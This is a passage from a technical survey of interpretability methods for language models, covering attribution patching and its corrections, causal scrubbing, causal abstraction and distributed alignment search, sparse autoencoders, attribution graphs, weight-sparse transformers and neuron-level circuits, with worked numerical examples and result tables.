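Attribution patching keeps only the first term. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. For small changes, the second term accounts for most of the error.

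Suppose a unit computes x² and patching again changes x from 2 to −1. The output falls from 4 to 1, a change of −3. The gradient at 2 is 4, so attribution patching predicts 4 · (−3) = −12. The second derivative is 2, so the second term is ½ · 2 · (−3)² = 9. Adding this to −12 gives −3, the exact change. The correction would not help with max(0, x), whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it doesn't exist. The method is better suited to the smoother functions that many current language models use.

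Zhang and Wang calculate Hδ with a second backward pass, which avoids building the whole matrix. They also divide the size of the second term by the size of the original estimate, and a higher ratio means the estimate is less reliable. In the x² example, the ratio is 9/12 = 0.75. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

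They found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, not from the patched component. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the individual neuron's activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron alone produced errors of more than 750%.

The main test compared the estimates with exact patching for the five components with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides δ into five equal parts and recalculates the gradient and curvature for each.

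| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A single step made the Pythia estimates much worse because the activations changed too much for a local approximation. On factual recall, the errors remained large even with five steps. Zhang and Wang could also average gradients along the path in smaller models, but this did no better on factual recall. The correction therefore works well for some behaviours but doesn't make gradient estimates reliable in general.

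The errors can affect a circuit. For example, head 4.11, a previous-token head in the hand-traced Mary and John circuit, ranked 7th under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, the five-step version raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

The correction takes more compute than attribution patching, which scores every component with a single backward pass. It needs two backward passes per head for each prompt, or ten in the five-step version, and even the reliability score requires the second-order term. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head, which normally requires less compute than a backward pass. A researcher with a short list of doubtful heads therefore seems to have little reason to use the correction instead of patching them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang later developed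 a method that uses a few exact measurements to learn and correct the typical errors in the other estimates.

### Searching without corrupted prompts

Of the 13 methods in Seth and colleagues' library, 11 need matched pairs of prompts. Such pairs are easy to generate from a template, such as the Mary and John sentences, but much harder to write for ordinary questions and answers. The other two methods are IBCircuit, which trains masks using only clean prompts, and CD-T, which divides each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the network.

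*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) proposed another way to avoid corrupted prompts. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, uses gradients with respect to the network's weights instead of its activations. The idea is that different wordings of the same problem should produce gradients with a common part that reflects the task, while the rest varies with the wording.

1. For each of 100 examples of a task, the researchers write five paraphrases and average their gradients.
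2. They divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer.
3. In each block, they use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. They keep enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size.
4. They score each component by multiplying its share of these directions by the consistency of its block.

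To measure consistency, they scale each example's gradient to length 1, average the scaled gradients, and take the length of the average. For two gradients, the consistency is 1 if they point the same way, about 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. They adjust the share for the number of weights, so that large components don't score highly just because of their size.

On the Mary and John task, the ten highest-ranked heads were all in the hand-traced circuit of 26 heads, as were EAP-IG's top ten. The researchers also patched the top-ranked heads with corrupted activations on 12 tasks to see how quickly performance fell. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, their rankings performed about as well as those of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. On four of these six, their rankings did better than all three when they patched ten heads or fewer. Simpler scores based on the size or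 consistency of the same gradients did worse, so the decomposition seems to help.

The researchers then compared the directions found for different tasks. Nine heads, all in the first three layers, mattered for most of the tasks. Seven heads appeared to be specific to the Mary and John task, and six of these were S-inhibition heads, name movers or backup name movers in the hand-traced circuit.

This method still needs paraphrases, and its metrics, such as logit difference, require a wrong answer to compare with the right one. It ranks heads and MLP weight matrices but doesn't identify the edges between them. A gradient with respect to the weights shows where changing them would affect the task. That may not be where the network normally carries the information, as Hase and colleagues found for stored facts. The evidence that the top-ranked heads matter comes from the patching test, which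 does use corrupted prompts.

### Cost, faithfulness and scale

The methods differ most in how the compute they need grows. ACDC needs more compute as the number of edges rises, whereas the compute for Edge Pruning depends mainly on the number of training steps and the size of the network.

| Method | Passes through the network | Paired prompts | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per prompt for every edge tested | Yes | GPT-2 small in the original study |
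| Edge Pruning | Forward and backward passes at every training step | Yes | CodeLlama-13B |
| EAP | Two forward and one backward per pair | Yes | GPT-2 small in the original study, later models with billions of parameters |
| EAP-IG | About five times as many gradient calculations as EAP | Yes | GPT-2 small in the original study, later models with billions of parameters |
| AtP* | Attribution patching, plus less than two forward passes and one backward pass per layer | Yes | Pythia-12B |
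| Second-order correction | Two backward passes per head and prompt, or ten with five steps | Yes | Gemma-2-9B |
| Spectral circuit analysis | One forward and one backward per paraphrase | No, but five paraphrases per example | Pythia-160M |

Bhaskar and colleagues compared one method from each family on Mary and John sentences from 30 templates, keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. They measured KL divergence (lower is better) on new sentences.

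| Method | Divergence with 200 examples | Time | Divergence with 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than random guessing. EAP's result is more surprising because Syed and colleagues had found that it recovered hand-traced circuits well. Edge Pruning has an advantage here because it trains directly on KL divergence, but it was tested on new sentences, so it probably didn't just memorise the training examples. The comparison doesn't include EAP-IG.

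Researchers can also combine the methods. When Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard most of the edges and then ran ACDC on the rest, they recovered the Python documentation circuit better than with EAP alone. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using EAP the same way before Edge Pruning. A fast first stage makes a slower search practical on larger networks, but the slower search can't recover an edge that the first stage wrongly discarded.

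## Testing a whole explanation at once

Faithfulness and path patching test which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what each part computes. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction test both by comparing the network with a simple algorithm meant to describe it.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

If a component only computes whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should not hurt the network's performance. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this idea into a test. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network, a simpler graph of the proposed steps, and a list of which component carries out which step. The test makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows in the same run and measures how well the network still performs.

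In the researchers' example, a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results. Component C and the third number don't matter. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "yes". The test works backwards from the output:

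1. For D, choose a random input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, choose a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, choose one that agrees on the second number, such as (2, 1, 6). For C, choose any input.
3. Run A with 4 as the first number and B with 1 as the second, taking the other numbers from random inputs.
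4. Pass the activations of A, B and C to D, and compute the output.

If the hypothesis is right, A outputs "yes", B outputs "no" and D combines them into "yes", still the right answer for (5, 6, 7). If A instead checks whether the first number is greater than 4, the final output changes to "no". The researchers repeat this with many random choices, average the loss, and rescale it so that 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled.

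### A network that matches brackets

The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it opens. For example, "(())" is balanced, but ")(" and "())(" are not. The researchers proposed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the two counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket, while head 2.1 checks the nesting depth at every position. They then added claims about how these heads get their information.

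| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, and the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, and the inputs to head 2.1 | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, so errors in them hurt performance more. Even 72% is worse than it sounds, because the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the original network. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of only about 0.57. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of the strings correctly, but its loss was high because it was very confident when it was wrong.

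The test did help the researchers improve their explanations. It showed, as path patching had, that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete. That account recovered only 35% of performance, and similar refinements raised this to 86%.

But a good score doesn't prove that the labels are right. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. If they usually occur together, the wrong label may barely lower the score. When the researchers left out the check on the first bracket, an explanation with only the roles of the three heads still recovered 88%, compared with 93% with the check included.

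An incomplete hypothesis can also score too well. If it treats components like the negative name movers as irrelevant, the test scrambles their activations, which can improve performance and hide what is missing.

One of the researchers later wrote that this was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But the researcher had come to doubt that anyone could find very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models, and said the results had led the team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter reported that explanations of small arithmetic networks did quite well on the test.

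### Running the same intervention on an algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Causal abstraction also covers swaps that should change it. Researchers align each step of an algorithm with a part of the network, change a step in both, and check whether the outputs still agree. The swaps in BERT that tested for a relation between two nouns were an early example. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the method as a general theory.

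Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The input is four numbers, each 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm has three steps:

- B₁: do x₁ and x₂ match?
- B₂: do x₃ and x₄ match?
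- Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same, and "no" otherwise.

The network's first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the rest of the network computes

output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The proposed alignment pairs B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and B₂ with h₃ and h₄.

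Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 1, 0). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm answers "no". In the network, p is 0 and q is 1, so the output is 0.01. We then replace the value of B₁ with its value from a source input, (1, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair differs. In the algorithm, both pairs now differ, so the answer becomes "yes". In the network, copying h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 from the source makes p and q both 1. The output is max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0, which also means "yes".

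Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm:

IIA = matching answers / swaps tried

The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. With this alignment, swapping B₁ gives the right answer every time, so the IIA is 100%. If we wrongly align B₁ with h₁ alone, 176 of the 256 answers match, so the IIA is 69%. Unit h₁ detects the pair (1, 0) but not (0, 1), so the swap transfers only part of the information.

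A perfect score shows that the network responds to these swaps as the algorithm does, but a different algorithm could predict the same responses. A middling score is harder to interpret, because the explanation may work well on some inputs and fail on others.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found such a case in a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". At one location in layer 7, the IIA for the final answer was about 0.78. They looked for groups of inputs within which almost every swap worked. In one large group, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer depended only on o₃. A feature that tracks o₃ would therefore match the final answer on these inputs. They added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate step, repeated the search, and eventually recovered the full set of steps.

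### Learning where a step is stored

Trained networks rarely store each step of an algorithm in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned a more general version of the matching task. Researchers could not align the algorithm with sets of the network's neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the activations into new coordinates that mix the neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how models choose pronouns, gives a formula for the swap. With one source input it amounts to three steps:

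1. Multiply the base and source activations by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and continue the run.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one per neuron, and their sum stores the step we want to change. The activation is (1, 3) on the base input and (4, 2) on the source input. A 45-degree rotation turns the two numbers into coordinates proportional to their sum and their difference. Swapping only the sum coordinate and rotating back gives (2, 4). The sum is now 6, as in the source, and the second number is still 2 larger than the first, as in the base. Swapping only the first neuron would give (4, 3), and swapping only the second would give (1, 2), so neither swap would produce the source's sum.

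To find R, researchers choose a location in the network and a value for k. For each pair of inputs, they run the algorithm with the swap to get the answer it predicts. They then adjust R by gradient descent to make the network more likely to give that answer, without changing the network's weights. Finally, they measure IIA on new pairs. A variant, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. Researchers still have to choose the location, and *PLOT* (2026) proposes finding it with optimal transport, a technique for matching one distribution to another.

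### Any algorithm can fit if the map is unrestricted

A rotation is a limited kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the idea trivial. With no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network that meets five conditions:

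- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why this is possible. If every input produces a unique activation, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activation and assigning whatever value the algorithm's step should have. When a swap changes that value, the map can convert the new value into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the match is perfect even if the network never computes the step.

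The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. On the matching task, rotations had a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. More flexible, non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers. In an untrained network, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

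They also studied the Mary and John task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm first determines the order of the names, then uses that order to choose the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA in models of every size with random weights. These untrained models couldn't do the task, so the map must have supplied most of the ability to choose the right name. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task.

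One algorithm for the matching task had an IIA of around 50% with every map. It copies the first input unchanged and computes the answer from it in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the activations seemed to contain the information. So in practice, a flexible map makes a high score much easier to get but doesn't guarantee one.

### Which maps to allow

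One response is to allow only simple maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end, as we would expect if the score reflected something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring rotations, and some networks do store information non-linearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains non-linear maps on swaps to find features stored this way.

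*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) keeps some of the network's original activations, replaces the mechanisms that produce the others to get a smaller network, and tests that network with swaps. Because its map isn't learned, the map can't learn the task itself, but the method can only describe steps in terms of the activations it keeps.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out how far researchers can change a map without losing a valid alignment. Suppose two bits, x₁ and x₂, each store one step. We can replace them with y₁, which is 1 when the bits differ, and y₂ = x₂ without losing information. But the steps no longer have separate locations, because reading x₁ now requires both new bits, and setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁.

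Reversible changes within each step's group of coordinates, followed by reordering the coordinates, provably preserve every alignment built on those groups, and any other change breaks at least one such alignment. This result identifies which changes keep a valid alignment valid, but it can't show that the original alignment was valid.

### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They also accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map connects the two, because the map still lets someone control the network. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network does in new situations, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so. They cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find the steps of an algorithm and could then better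 predict how well models would do on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on entirely different names, the IIA was low. But their maps generalised to new examples of the kind they were trained on, even in untrained networks. Testing on randomly held-out examples is therefore too weak, and the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

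Even rotations can fail on new inputs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in arithmetic with four-digit numbers. The researchers trained on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested on 64 new pairs. The swap produced the predicted answer for one of the 64 in one version of the model and for eight in another.

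Success on new inputs still doesn't show that the network normally does what the swap does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that swapping a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation. Suppose the source activation differs from the base by (3, 1), and the output equals the second number. Copying the entire activation raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction (0.6, 0.8) adds (1.56, 2.08), which raises the output by 2.08. The swap leaves out the rest of the difference, (1.44, −1.08), which would have lowered the output by 1.08.

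DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The problem persisted on new inputs. On the test prompts of one factual benchmark, the learned effect just before the output was too large in 223 of the 224 cases where the researchers expected an excess. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effect came within about 3% of that target in the median case.

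Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always comparing a learned swap with copying the whole activation at the same location. At 4,300 locations, the learned swap changed the output, but copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the same layer was copied with it. They advise against treating a successful swap at such a location as evidence that the network uses that location. The comparison measures only the size of the effect, so a direction can pass it without storing the step that the algorithm describes.

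## Circuits built from features, neurons or sparse weights

A circuit explains little if each of its units has several unrelated roles. Researchers call such units polysemantic. One example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that partly overlaps with the others.

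Two numbers are enough to represent three concepts in this way. Each concept is assigned an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart, and projecting the activation onto an arrow measures how strongly its concept is present. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero leaves only the first. If the first two are present together, their readings are 0.5 each instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts occur at once. The individual numbers are also hard to interpret, because each one changes with several concepts.

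### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of features, most of which are zero on any given input:

x = Σ_i f_i · v_i + b + error

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖error‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. A larger λ gives a simpler description and usually a larger error.

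In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated each of these features as a component of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used gradients to estimate the effect of patching it. They also treated the errors as components, so that the circuit would account for everything in the original activations. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

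The comparison favours features, because a single error component can carry everything the autoencoder missed at one place in the network. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit the researchers examined by hand had 86 components and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Readable units let people edit a circuit by judgement. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

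### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how an MLP layer computes the next one. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, using features that are mostly inactive. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If a_k stands for the feature activations at layer k, the prediction for layer ℓ is

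ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} · a_k

Training minimises the squared difference between each ŷ_ℓ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on active features:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i)

W_i contains all the output weights of feature i, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

The researchers then build an attribution graph, which traces how the features produce one output on one prompt.

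1. They replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer test model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. They had limited the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.
2. They choose a prompt and add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors at their original values. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
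3. They compute the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by a fixed weight, and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. If t receives 2 from one feature, 1.5 from another and −0.5 from an error term, its input is 3.
4. They prune the graph, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
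5. They label the remaining features from examples of text that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. They increase or suppress groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is essential because the exact match in step 2 holds by construction. The error terms would correct even a bad transcoder's output.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

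*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by recalling a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised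 link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, not a measured score. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

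Freezing attention hides why the model attends where it does. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting "Sally" as the next word, but it omits the matching of one "Aunt" with the other, the main step in an induction head. In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a method for adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

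Error terms can also hide the most important part of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

A transcoder can also produce the right values through a different computation from the original model's. To test for this, Lindsey and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Some intervention tests are weaker evidence than they look, because they hold part of the network fixed, which guarantees certain effects. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

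Even an accurate graph can mislead if its labels are wrong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mainly connects to features for numerical colour codes in computer programs, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code.

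The team then gave a language model groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw a list of each feature's later connections. There were only ten groups, but the result suggests that the usual method of labelling features by the text that activates them is a poor guide to what they cause.

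### Connections that do not help the model

A graph for one prompt doesn't describe the model's behaviour on other prompts. The weights between features apply to every prompt and so could support a more general explanation, but many of them may be interference weights, which connect features only because their directions overlap. The readings of −0.5 in the three-concept example arise this way. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

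In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson identified interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer (*Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*). The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh its effect.

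They score a weight's helpfulness by how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove it. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the predictions, whether good or bad:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability p. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of one token and nothing to the others. The effectiveness is ½ · 4 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18 if that token has a probability of 10%, but only about 0.0002 if its probability is 0.01%. A large weight to "utions" can therefore have almost no effect when that token is very unlikely.

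Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. But the remaining 30% is still about 100 million weights, because writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs had expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half the weights were helpful on average, so a better way of ranking them probably wouldn't shorten the list much. The researchers conclude that they need different units, in which the same computation uses fewer connections.

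### Training a network with few connections

Another option is to train a network with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

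To measure circuit size, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, then trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a chosen accuracy. Circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model closes a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its nodes are smaller than attention heads and include individual neurons and residual stream channels.

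1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list in a new input would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. This circuit was less tidy, however, and the simplified account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

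*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of a dense model.

The main drawback is that the sparse model is a different network from the one people use. Gao and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, so they don't expect to train leading models this way. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, and they call these results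 preliminary.

A pruned circuit may not even describe the sparse model accurately. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results on simple English tasks, such as choosing a pronoun to match a name, but found several signs that the circuits were unfaithful. Training optimizes the masks to do the task with few parts, not to match the model's own computation. Gao and colleagues themselves say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

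### The case for ordinary neurons

Features and sparse training would be less necessary if ordinary neurons were easier to understand than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons should have used neurons' activations instead of the output that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The layer computes this output by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so each number in it mixes many neurons.

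Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons chosen by relevance patching were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, matching the results for autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same kinds of groups as the features in Claude. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

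Neurons belong to the original network, so these circuits need no error terms. But the researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by how strongly they activated, not by their effect on the output. The two studies measured different things, so neither shows which unit is better.

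*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced the idea of superposition with a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across dog neurons. The new essay argues that later neurons never use that combination, and that the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers came from flaws in the architecture. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

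Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures developed from an earlier role. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. It is also easy to see a connection between two uses after finding them in the same neuron.

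Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, offer stronger evidence, because their tests use descriptions to make predictions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

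- A language model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description can rule most of it out. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. The descriptions therefore lose fidelity by leaving out weak activity, which matters little on average but could matter on a particular input. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

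Other evidence suggests that single neurons are not always the right unit. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study of vision models in which individual neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* reports that models represent days of the week and months of the year as loops. A position on a loop takes at least two numbers to describe, so one neuron or one feature direction cannot capture it.

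Even if neurons were readable, the connections between them might not be. Neurons are connected through the residual stream, which usually has fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons, so their directions must overlap too. The misleading weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, connects an input token directly to an output token. Both tokens have an obvious meaning, but the connection does not help the model.

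## Checking discovery methods against known mechanisms

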